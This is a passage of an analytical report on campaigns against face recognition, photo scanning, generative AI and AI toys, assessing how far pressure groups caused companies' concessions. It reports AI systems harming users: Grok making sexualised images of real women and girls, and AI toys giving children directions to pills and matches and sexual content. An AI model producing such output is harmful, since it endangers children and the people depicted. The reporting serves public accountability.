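Laws can apply to both buyers and sellers. ACLU (2021) listed cities and states that had already restricted police use of face recognition, and police under such a law cannot avoid it by switching suppliers. The federal bill of September 2026 would go further and require explicit permission from Congress for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

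Without such laws, campaigners must persuade one buyer at a time. In August 2026 EFF and seven British groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, wrote to Nottinghamshire Police to oppose its planned use of live face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). If they succeed, the decision will protect people in only one English county, and a different force will still use the cameras in Brighton.

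## Cameras, smart glasses and photo scanning

People choose their phones, doorbells and glasses, but they rarely choose the face recognition that police use on them. By King's account of boycotts, companies that make these consumer products should therefore concede to campaigns more easily than a police supplier would. Apple, Meta and Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, have each backed away from a planned feature after public criticism. Campaigners have a good claim to credit for Apple's decision, and a weaker one for Meta's and Ring's.

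### Apple's photo scanning

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that when users uploaded photos to iCloud, their iPhones would check the photos for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code that stays the same when someone resizes the photo, and compare it with the codes of images that child protection groups had already identified. Once an account reached about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt small copies of the matching photos, and its staff would check them before reporting the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

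NCMEC and Thorn, a charity that develops software for finding abuse images, supported the plan. In 2020, Facebook sent NCMEC about 20 million reports and Apple sent 265. Pictures of a child's abuse can circulate for decades, and matching finds copies without anyone looking through the rest of a person's photos. A new family picture of a child in the bath would match only by error. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

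Privacy groups had two main objections. Apple would run the check on the customer's own device, whereas other companies scanned pictures on their own servers. The software would also work equally well with any other list of images, so a government could order Apple to add protest posters or banned religious material. Apple replied that it would refuse such orders and would use only codes supplied by at least two child protection organisations in different countries. Critics doubted that Apple could keep refusing a government that controlled its access to a large market.

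The campaign formed within days. Thousands of people, many of them security researchers and programmers, signed an open letter. On 19 August more than 90 civil society groups wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asking him to abandon the plan. EFF also collected more than 25,000 petition signatures. On 3 September Apple postponed the photo check and the other child safety features it had announced, citing "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others". EFF and Fight for the Future still held protests outside Apple shops later that month.

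Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, telling WIRED that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". In August 2023 a new child safety group, the Heat Initiative, told Apple it would campaign to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning would give data thieves new openings and could start a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", much the same argument that critics had used against him two years earlier.

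Apple had other reasons to hesitate. Outside programmers had extracted an early version of the matching software from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same code. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks. Apple staff also objected on internal message boards. Both overlapped with the campaign, because many of the researchers had signed the letters and the staff were worried about the same government demands.

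Encryption is a less convincing alternative explanation for Apple's cancellation of photo scanning than it looks. On the day Apple confirmed the cancellation, it also offered customers end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from reading them. That would have ruled out scanning on Apple's servers but not on the phone, and many observers had assumed in 2021 that Apple designed the phone check so that it could encrypt everything else. EFF had also been asking Apple to encrypt iCloud backups since 2019.

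There is strong evidence that the campaign influenced Apple. The company did what the campaign demanded, mentioned advocacy groups when it first backed down, and was not required to change by any law or lawsuit. The evidence is stronger for the delay than for the cancellation, which came 15 months later.

Apple released another of the features in altered form. It had planned for its Messages app to warn children about nude pictures and to alert the parents of under-13s who opened them anyway. Critics feared that the alerts could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents. Apple released the warnings in December 2021 without the alerts, which brought the feature closer to what campaigners wanted.

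Apple has also been sued for cancelling the scanning. In December 2024, abuse survivors filed a class action in California, arguing that Apple had designed a way to find the images and then failed to use it. They estimated that 2,680 people might qualify and sought more than $1.2 billion. West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple on similar grounds in February 2026. Because the campaign against scanning succeeded, some of the pictures that Apple would have reported are presumably still in its customers' accounts.

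The critics' fear of government demands has gained some support since then. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British customers after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple did not build the access, but it is impossible to know whether it would have been as firm about a list of forbidden images.

### Facebook's photo tagging and the Illinois law

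Facebook used to recognise faces in the photos its users posted. In November 2021 its owner, Meta, announced that it would close the system and delete more than a billion faceprints, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise people. Meta cited "growing societal concerns", a phrase that the ACLU and its allies later quoted in a letter to the company (ACLU, 2026).

Privacy groups had opposed the system for a decade, and EPIC had complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission in 2011. But Facebook also faced expensive legal claims. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a faceprint, and lets each person sue for between $1,000 and $5,000 per violation. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015, and according to EFF, the case ended in March 2021 with a $650 million settlement. In 2019 Facebook had also settled a broader privacy investigation by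 the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion and agreed to get users' consent before running face recognition on them.

The law alone may have been enough to close the system. Suggesting names for faces is worth little to a social network if each new state law can lead to another settlement of that size. But the company had already switched to asking for consent, and it said in 2021 that more than a third of its daily users had agreed, so it could have kept the system for them. The closure also came a few weeks after a former employee, Frances Haugen, published internal documents that embarrassed the company, when it needed good news about its conduct.

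The case for crediting campaigners is partial and close to weak. It is a little stronger if the law's history counts, because the ACLU's Illinois branch promoted the law. Texas sued over the same system only in 2022, after the shutdown, so Meta could at most have been anticipating the suit. Texas is sometimes listed as a cause because Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024.

Meta later reversed part of the withdrawal. It had kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, according to Weeks in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted*. In October 2024 the company began testing face recognition again, to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. Those uses are narrower than the old one and harder to object to, but the plan for its glasses was much broader.

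### Meta's smart glasses

Meta sells glasses with cameras under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, which reportedly sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing face recognition for the glasses under the internal name Name Tag and might launch it that year. The newspaper quoted an internal document that proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups likely to attack Meta would have their resources "focused on other concerns".

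Meta replied that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything, Weeks reports. On the day the story appeared, EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to intervene. On 17 March three senators demanded details of the plan (Senator Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026). One of them, Edward Markey, had also questioned Mattel about Aristotle.

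That spring, the Consumer Federation of America and its allies, 64 signatories in all, urged Meta to reverse course. On 13 April the ACLU and 74 other organisations sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, a longer letter with six demands. More than a dozen groups signed both appeals, and the signatories ranged from domestic violence charities to trade unions.

The ACLU coalition demanded that Meta release no face recognition on any wearable device, disclose any discussions with immigration and police agencies about the glasses, and stop opposing laws that would require consent for biometric data. The signatories wrote that design changes, opt-outs and gradual safeguards could not resolve their concerns. They feared that stalkers, abusive former partners and federal agents would be able to secretly identify strangers. Two Harvard students had already identified strangers on the Boston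 subway in 2024 by connecting ordinary Meta glasses to a commercial face search service.

### The code that disappeared in a day

On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that much of the feature was already in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. More than 50 million phones had the app. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) notes that Meta had added core components as early as January and that the feature did not appear to be switched on.

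The code contained every step a working face recognition system needs. One AI model found a face in the camera's view, another cropped it and a third turned it into a faceprint, which EFF describes as a series of 2,048 numbers. The app would then compare the faceprint with those stored on the phone and alert the wearer if it recognised someone. It was also set up to crop, index and store the faces it did not recognise. EFF examined the app and confirmed that the code was there. Another researcher added a face by hand and found that the glasses then detected that person.

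Before WIRED published its findings, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, dismissed them, saying "the feature does not exist". That was true only in that customers could not use it. On Friday, the day after the report, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the facial recognition code removed. The following Monday, Stone called the feature "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports these events and adds that Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the story.

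Meta very probably removed the code in reaction to WIRED's report, since it could easily strip unused code from an app in a day. Another possible cause is a privacy bill that the Massachusetts House of Representatives had passed unanimously that week, which would let people sue companies. This is less likely because the bill was not yet law, and its passage doesn't explain why Meta acted on that particular Friday.

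The case for crediting the campaign with the removal is weak. The report by WIRED, a news organisation that made no demand, is a better explanation. The removal also falls short of what the coalitions had demanded eight weeks earlier, a public promise never to release the feature, which Meta has not given. EFF wrote that Meta had "quietly acquiesced" to demands and that "we won this round", but it also predicted that Meta's plans would survive.

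The campaign may have had more influence on timing. The leaked document indicates that someone at Meta expected opposition from civil society and wanted to launch when that opposition would be weakest. Companies seldom leave such clear evidence that they consider campaigners. The document may also have strengthened the opposition, since both coalitions quoted it and the publicity gave dozens of busy groups a reason to sign. If Meta postponed a launch because its critics were not distracted after all, the campaign deserves credit for the delay, but only Meta's planning documents from after February could show whether that happened.

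Meta was still considering face recognition a month after it removed the code. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an interview with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. He said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room with them, and that veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. According to Bosworth, both groups wanted help only with people they already knew, not a central database of faces.

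This is the best argument for the feature, and the senators had acknowledged it in March. A system limited to friends who agree to be recognised would serve most of the people Bosworth described and be of little use to a stalker looking for a stranger's name. But the glasses have to scan everyone in view to find those friends, and EFF argues that Meta could never get consent from all the bystanders. An app could reduce the risk considerably by deleting the other faces immediately, but the code that WIRED found would have stored them.

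Pressure on Meta has since moved to Congress, where Markey and Senator Ron Wyden opened an inquiry into the glasses on 29 October 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, reports that they asked what safety tests Meta had run before releasing the glasses and what safeguards it has now. The nickname comes from the internet, where people had been complaining about wearers secretly filming others. Meta has until 25 November to answer, according to Mangalam (2026) in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI camera*.

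### Ring and Flock Safety

Ring makes doorbells and home security cameras. Flock Safety sells police a network of cameras that log number plates with the time and place, and alert officers when a car is on a list of wanted vehicles. In October 2025 the companies announced that they would connect Flock's system to Community Requests, a Ring feature that lets police ask camera owners near an incident for footage.

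On 8 February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, which uses AI to look for a lost dog in recordings from neighbours' outdoor cameras. Many viewers saw that a network able to find a dog could also find a person. Ring and Flock cancelled their integration, a separate feature, four days later.

The two companies described the cancellation as a joint decision but explained it differently. Ring (2026) wrote that a comprehensive review had found the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and did not mention any criticism. Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) attributed the decision to conversations with customers, public officials and community stakeholders about accountability, transparency and lawful use. In the same statement, Flock first called the change a pause and then a cancellation.

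Flock's account is more plausible. A company can underestimate what an integration requires, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for the review to reach that conclusion in the week of the advertisement. Security Systems News also describes months of earlier public anger at Flock over the use of its network by federal agencies such as ICE. The partnership would have linked Ring's doorbells to deportations in the public mind. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press report, also presents the cancellation as following the reaction to the advertisement.

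It is less clear that there was a campaign to credit, because most of the public reaction was a backlash by viewers. Senator Markey's office (2026) credited both the backlash and his years of oversight for the outcome, but his most recent letters had made a different request, that Ring stop adding face recognition to its doorbells. The evidence supports at least partial attribution to public pressure in general, but only weak attribution to any organised campaign.

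Ring kept Search Party, Familiar Faces and Community Requests, the features that had alarmed people. It had introduced Familiar Faces, which recognises regular visitors at the door, in December 2025 despite Markey's objections. Ring did not offer that feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, where laws restrict the technology. It defended Community Requests by citing the shooting near Brown University in December 2025, after which seven neighbours shared 168 videos with the police, one of which led to a new witness. Ring publishes every request, and owners can ignore any of them.

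Ring cancelled only the part that had not started, its planned partnership with Flock. No customer's video ever went to Flock, so users and police lost nothing, and Ring lost little beyond the planning work. The cancellation also let Ring respond to anger about Search Party without changing it. Flock had more to lose because its business depends on public contracts, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that cities were ending their own agreements with the company.

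Before Community Requests, police could ask for footage through Ring's neighbourhood app, and EFF, Fight for the Future and other groups campaigned against the arrangement for years. Ring closed that tool in January 2024, and EFF declared a victory. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, returned to run the company in 2025, and by that autumn Community Requests let police send requests again, this time through Axon, a supplier of body cameras and evidence storage. Ring's partnership with Axon continued after its partnership with Flock ended.

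### Music festivals, venues and shops

In autumn 2019, Fight for the Future asked large music festivals to promise not to scan their audiences' faces, and published a list of which had agreed and which had not. The campaign had support from musicians, who were the festivals' main attraction and could embarrass them. More than 40 festivals said they would not use face recognition, and the group claimed victory.

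The pledges closely matched the campaign's demand, but few of the festivals seem to have been using facial recognition, and it is easy to promise not to start. There was some basis for concern, because in 2018 Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, had invested in Blink Identity, a start-up that wanted to replace tickets with a face scan at the gate. Live Nation responded to the campaign by saying it had no plans to use the technology at its festivals. The campaign obtained public statements that the festivals would probably not have made otherwise, but it may only have confirmed what they were already doing. The pledges also didn't provide for inspections, so outsiders would have to rely on a festival or its security contractor to admit a change.

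Other venues went ahead with face scanning. Madison Square Garden in New York had been scanning visitors since at least 2018. In late 2022 it used the system to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner, including a mother who was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to see the Rockettes. Fight for the Future then organised more than 100 musicians to boycott venues that scan faces, but the Garden did not stop. Since 2023, several baseball stadiums have introduced entry by face scan, which fans sign up for to avoid queues. This is harder to oppose because the people being scanned have agreed to it and often like it.

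In July 2021, Fight for the Future and more than 35 other groups asked retailers to rule out face recognition, and again published their answers. Some large chains said they did not use it. The clearest withdrawal came earlier, in 2020, when the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid switched off its face recognition cameras while Reuters was investigating. It had used them in about 200 shops to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, after finding that the system had wrongly flagged customers, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

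Retailers are still adopting facial recognition. Sainsbury's, one of Britain's largest supermarket chains, began a trial in two shops in September 2025 to identify people staff had reported for theft or violence. In January 2026, shoppers at Wegmans supermarkets in New York City noticed signs saying that the company was collecting biometric data, including facial recognition. A city law requires the signs. In places without such a law, shoppers may not know that a store uses the technology, and a campaign cannot start until somebody notices.

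## Image generators, chatbots and AI toys

Companies that sell generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or video on request) can change their products faster than camera makers can, because most of the software runs on their own servers. In the main disputes of 2025 and 2026, companies made the important concession between one day and one year after the pressure began.

| Product | Who pressed | Time to the main concession | What the company did |
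|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instagram image feature | Users, then an actors' union | 3 days after launch | Withdrew the feature, kept the image generator |
| OpenAI's Sora video app | Studios, estates, an actors' union | 3 to 20 days after launch | Tightened rules on characters and likenesses |
| xAI's Grok | Regulators, governments, women's groups | About two weeks after the images spread | Limited edits of real people |
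| Character.AI | Parents, child safety groups, regulators | A year after the first parent's lawsuit over a death | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s |
| FoloToy's talking bear | A consumer group that tests toys | Days after the test results | Suspended sales for about a week |
| AI toys on Amazon and eBay | Child safety groups, consumer groups, journalists | 9 and 11 days after an open letter | Removed most or all such toys from some or all of their sites |
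| OpenAI's GPT-4o | Users | 1 day after its removal | Restored it for paying users |

Character.AI, the slowest company to concede, gave up a whole group of its users, while OpenAI only had to switch an old model back on. How quickly a company conceded is therefore a better guide to how much it had to give up than to how strong its critics were. This fits the weight that Pi and colleagues give to a target's costs and alternatives among their five factors.

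### Meta's Instagram feature

On 7 July 2026 Meta added an image generator called Muse Image to its Meta AI chatbot. One feature let people ask for pictures based on photos from public Instagram accounts, and Meta included those accounts by default. Screenshots spread quickly, and many users asked whether they had agreed to this, according to Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. Meta pointed out that people could change the setting. The actor Hannah Einbinder told her Instagram followers to turn it off.

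On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and other media professionals, urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called anything less than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. The next day Meta said it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark" and had removed it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

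There is strong evidence that public criticism caused the withdrawal, since Meta gave feedback as its reason and had been defending the feature days earlier. Most of that criticism was unorganised, however. The main organised critic, the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA, joined only a day before Meta gave way. It had asked for an opt-in system, which Meta could have built while keeping the feature. The union was therefore a partial cause at most, although its public rebuke may have persuaded Meta that the complaints would not soon fade.

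Meta gave up very little. The feature was three days old, so few people could have come to rely on it, and if Meta had asked every account holder for consent, the feature would probably have had few pictures to use. Meta kept Muse Image itself, which accepts photos as input, so someone could presumably still save a stranger's Instagram picture and upload it, though that takes more effort than naming an account.

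It is also unclear whether the withdrawal is permanent. Reuters wrote, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Meta was discontinuing the feature. Lacsina cites a statement to TechCrunch that Meta had paused it and wanted time to refine it before deciding whether to bring it back. A new version would meet the union's demand if people had to switch it on themselves, but not if Meta only made the opt-out more visible.

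### OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. At launch, users could depict living people only if those people had opted in by recording themselves and choosing who could use their likeness. Users could depict dead public figures freely, and copyrighted characters unless the owner had told OpenAI to exclude them.

OpenAI dropped its opt-out rule for characters first. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, closer to the opt-in system for living people. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, publicly demanded action three days later. But OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule shortly before the launch, so it probably already knew they objected.

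OpenAI next made a partial change to its rule on depicting the dead. Users had been making crude videos of Martin Luther King, and his daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI also let representatives of other dead public figures request the same. It refused to require consent in advance, citing a strong free speech interest in depicting historical figures. An estate must therefore find out about the videos and object, and historical figures with no heirs or representatives have no such protection.

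OpenAI kept the same rule for living people but enforced it better. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora could reproduce his face and voice although he had never opted in, and he raised this with SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies. It expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to deal quickly with complaints.

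There is strong evidence that the King estate, and Cranston and his union, prompted OpenAI's changes to Sora. OpenAI named them and did roughly what they asked within three weeks of the launch. Their complaints had more force because several American states let celebrities or their heirs sue over the commercial use of a likeness. OpenAI also wanted Hollywood's business. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that excluded actors' faces and voices.

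On 11 November, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group with no licences to offer, demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora. It argued that the company had rushed the app out and that realistic fake videos endangered private individuals and public debate. OpenAI kept the app, which it had released for Android phones a week earlier. The estates and the union had each asked OpenAI only to protect particular people, which it could do with a filter.

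In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, a step close to what Public Citizen had demanded four months earlier. It probably did so for other reasons. OpenAI cited its need for computing power and a narrower set of priorities. Downloads had fallen steeply since the autumn, and video is expensive to generate. The Disney deal ended as well. OpenAI also let developers keep using the video model for several months after the app closed, which a company worried about fake videos would have had reason to avoid. The boycott of ChatGPT that had begun a few weeks before the announcement is not an obvious cause either, because it concerned military contracts.

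The earlier concessions may have contributed a little to Sora's decline, because some users had come for famous characters and faces, which the stricter filters blocked. Novelty apps also tend to lose users after their first months, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress them. Grok posted the altered images under the original post, where the people pictured and their followers could see them. xAI faced a wider range of opponents than any other company in this group, including several that could fine it or block Grok.

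Regulators and governments acted first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

On 14 January, 28 advocacy groups, including the women's groups UltraViolet and the National Organization for Women, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Three senators had made the same request five days earlier. Neither company removed either app, so the campaign appeared to have failed.

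In April 2026 NBC News reported on a letter in which Apple told the senators that it had privately threatened in January to remove Grok from its store, and that it had rejected one of xAI's proposed fixes as inadequate. An app store can put more pressure on a chatbot company, and do it faster, than most regulators can, so this threat may have mattered a great deal. The letter does not establish whether Apple acted because of the senators, the groups or its own rules, but it weakens the impression that asking Apple was useless.

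X made its first concession on 9 January, when it limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The British government condemned this as turning an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block requests for such images where they are illegal. Tying the block to national laws suggests that xAI was mainly worried about regulators.

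The case for crediting the 28 groups is weak, because they sent their letter on the day of the main concession. British women's groups have a better claim, because they had spent years pressing for a criminal offence of creating intimate images without consent. Parliament passed it in 2025, and the government hurried to bring it into force during the dispute over Grok. The women's groups had therefore helped create the legal threat before the scandal began. Even so, Grok went on producing some sexualised images of real people on X for at least ten weeks after the restrictions.

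### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Two Texas families sued that December, and more parents sued in September 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, worked on the cases.

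The company first responded by introducing a separate, more restricted model for under-18s in December 2024, and later offered parents a weekly summary of their child's activity. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. They would still be able to use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

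The lawsuits were a serious threat to Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. That removed the company's best hope of ending the litigation early. More plaintiffs could also come forward as teenagers kept using the chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

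Campaign groups had called for the change that the company eventually made. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates apps and films for families, advised in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In September, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which had also pressed Apple to revive photo scanning, published a test of Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours, about one every five minutes. The lawsuits sought damages and safer design, but did not by themselves require the company to stop serving minors altogether.

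Pending laws are a weaker explanation than the dates suggest. Two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October, a day before Character.AI's announcement, but the company could hardly have planned such a change overnight. Earlier that month, California's governor had signed a law that requires warnings and suicide-prevention procedures but lets minors use companions. He vetoed a stricter bill the same day, so the threat of a ban in Character.AI's home state had receded just before the company acted. Regulators were still a concern, as the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies in September.

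The company attributed the change to news reports, questions from regulators and feedback from safety experts and parents. It did not mention the lawsuits, but companies have legal reasons not to during a case. Attribution to the parents and campaign groups together is partial, but close to strong. The company did what they wanted without being required to by law, and they had a large part in the lawsuits and news coverage. But regulators were pressing the company at the same time, and their questions might have led to a similar result a few months later.

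The concession was expensive compared with others in this group, but the company could afford it. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The change depends on age checks, which estimate a user's age from behaviour and ask for further proof when the estimate is doubtful. Teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults can keep chatting, and only an outside test with teenage testers could show how often that happens.

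### The bear that came back in a week

A toy with a built-in chatbot picks up the child's words with a microphone, sends them over the internet to an AI model, usually one run by another company, and plays the answer through a speaker. Critics of such a toy therefore have at least three possible targets: the toymaker, the model's supplier and the shop.

The PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that surveys toys every year, first included AI toys in November 2025, when it tested three. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* reports that the bear gave directions for finding pills and step-by-step instructions for lighting matches when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral. With GPT-4o, its default model, it explained sexual fetishes and asked the tester which would be the most fun to explore.

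The testers had raised the subject of kink themselves, which few small children would do. But CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that they were surprised when Kumma discussed it at length and kept introducing new sexual topics.

FoloToy stopped selling all its toys within days, and told PIRG that it did so after "the concerns raised in your report", according to AFP. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking its rules on protecting minors. The evidence that PIRG's test prompted the suspension of sales is strong, although PIRG had not campaigned against FoloToy. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) covers Fairplay's warning to parents against all AI toys, which came out on 20 November, after FoloToy had suspended sales.

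Kumma was back on sale after a week. FoloToy announced that it had tested the toys and strengthened their safeguards, and it boasted that it was the only one of the three companies to suspend sales, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*. The bear's new listing did not mention GPT-4o. AFP found it on the company's website for $99, the same price as before, running on a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. FoloToy was therefore able to replace OpenAI as a supplier within days of OpenAI's sanction.

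R.J. Cross, who directed PIRG's work on the toys, told Futurism that a week seemed short and that the real question was whether the toys now performed better. FoloToy's own account is not enough to answer that question. If the new safeguards work, the toy was repaired, but otherwise the episode only interrupted sales briefly.

Other AI bears had stayed on sale throughout. Futurism found several on Amazon that November. The brand EBLOMA sold one of them, "built with ChatGPT", under various names, including WITPAW. PIRG's report had embarrassed one toymaker, but customers could still buy similar talking bears that nobody had tested.

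### The letter to Amazon and eBay

In autumn 2026 British campaigners counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the United Kingdom with no evidence of safety testing. One, a plush bunny for children aged three and over listed on Amazon and eBay, could speak 66 languages and imitate a parent's voice. When an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children talked to it as a young child would, it gave sexual answers and suggested that a child could consent to an adult's touch. Amazon began removing the bunny after the newspaper Byline Times asked about it, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*.

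*UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that, according to the parent-led group Set@16, the bunny was off sale for only around 48 hours. Toys can easily return to online marketplaces because many independent traders can offer the same toy, and each can list it again under a new name. Taking down one listing does not stop production. Amazon made a more lasting change to its Christmas toy catalogue, which campaigners say it reprinted without a page of AI toys.

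The failure of single removals explains why the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November asked them to drop the whole category. The signatories wanted companies to prove that these toys were safe before selling them, "not withdrawn one at a time after harm is found". Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, a press release for Fairplay, lists four demands:

1. Suspend all toys with generative chatbots that under-16s are likely to use.
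2. Keep them off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychological development and privacy.
3. Stop marketing chatbots to children as friends, and correct contradictory age labels.
4. Warn people who have already bought the toys, and offer refunds.

Nine days later, on 2 December, Amazon announced that brands would need its approval before selling AI toys and would have to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. By then it had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Ebloma, which makes the bear sold under many names. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the removals applied only in the United States and Canada and that AI companions for adults stayed on sale. Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's programme on young children, told Giella that Amazon had also missed a few children's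 toys.

eBay went further on 4 December. It banned the sale, on all its sites, of toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", in the words of a spokesperson whom Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*, quotes.

eBay's ban closely matches the coalition's first demand. Amazon's policy departs from it, because Amazon itself will decide which toys are safe enough and has not explained how, whereas the coalition wanted independent tests. Franz asked for experts to help write the rules. On the fourth demand there is no sign of progress. Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, which celebrates eBay's decision, makes no mention of refunds or of warnings to earlier buyers.

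### Who moved the retailers

Several organisations can claim some of the credit. Franz called the removals "incredible results" for the signatories of the letter. PIRG had published a second round of toy tests in November, and NBC News had run its own. Pixie-Paw, a plush cat from Contixo, described gang rape and executions in graphic detail when NBC's testers coaxed it. Amazon removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC had identified, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026). The Atlanta television station WSB-TV (Channel 2) had also tested AI toys, and it mentions its own investigation in the title of its report, *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026).

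The tests alone were enough to get some shops to act. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026), citing The Independent, reports that Walmart and Macy's tightened their controls about two weeks before Amazon did. That was several days before the coalition sent its letter, which was not addressed to either of them. Amazon's removals, at least the first ones, also match the tests better than the letter.

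New laws are the other main alternative explanation for these changes. In September California's governor signed a four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2027. On 24 November, the day after the coalition's letter, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Amazon confirmed that it would not sell the toys in California once the ban began, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

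These laws explain why the retailers expected to lose the business, but not why they gave it up in early December. Both laws would have let them sell through the Christmas season, and outside the two states for years afterwards. The possible reasons for the timing are the tests, the press coverage and the letter. But with bans coming in two large states, the retailers were giving up only a few weeks of strong sales and a market that other states might have closed anyway.

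Amazon's choice of countries is evidence against the letter being the main cause of its decision. Half of the campaign was British. The coalition had told Amazon about nearly 30 toys on its British site, and 52 members of the British Parliament had separately asked their government to stop such sales. But Amazon left its British site out of the new policy. The policy applied in the United States, where broadcasters had tested the toys and two states had passed bans, and in Canada.

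The coalition deserves only part of the credit for each company's decision, though the case is a little stronger for eBay. No law required a worldwide ban, and eBay did almost exactly what the letter asked. But eBay also acted two days after its largest competitor, while NBC was reporting on the toys it sold. If eBay had kept selling them, it would have become the obvious next target, just as Amazon and Kairos stood out once IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had improved their face-analysis software. The coalition had helped put eBay in that position by naming the two retailers together.

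### What the toy bans may miss

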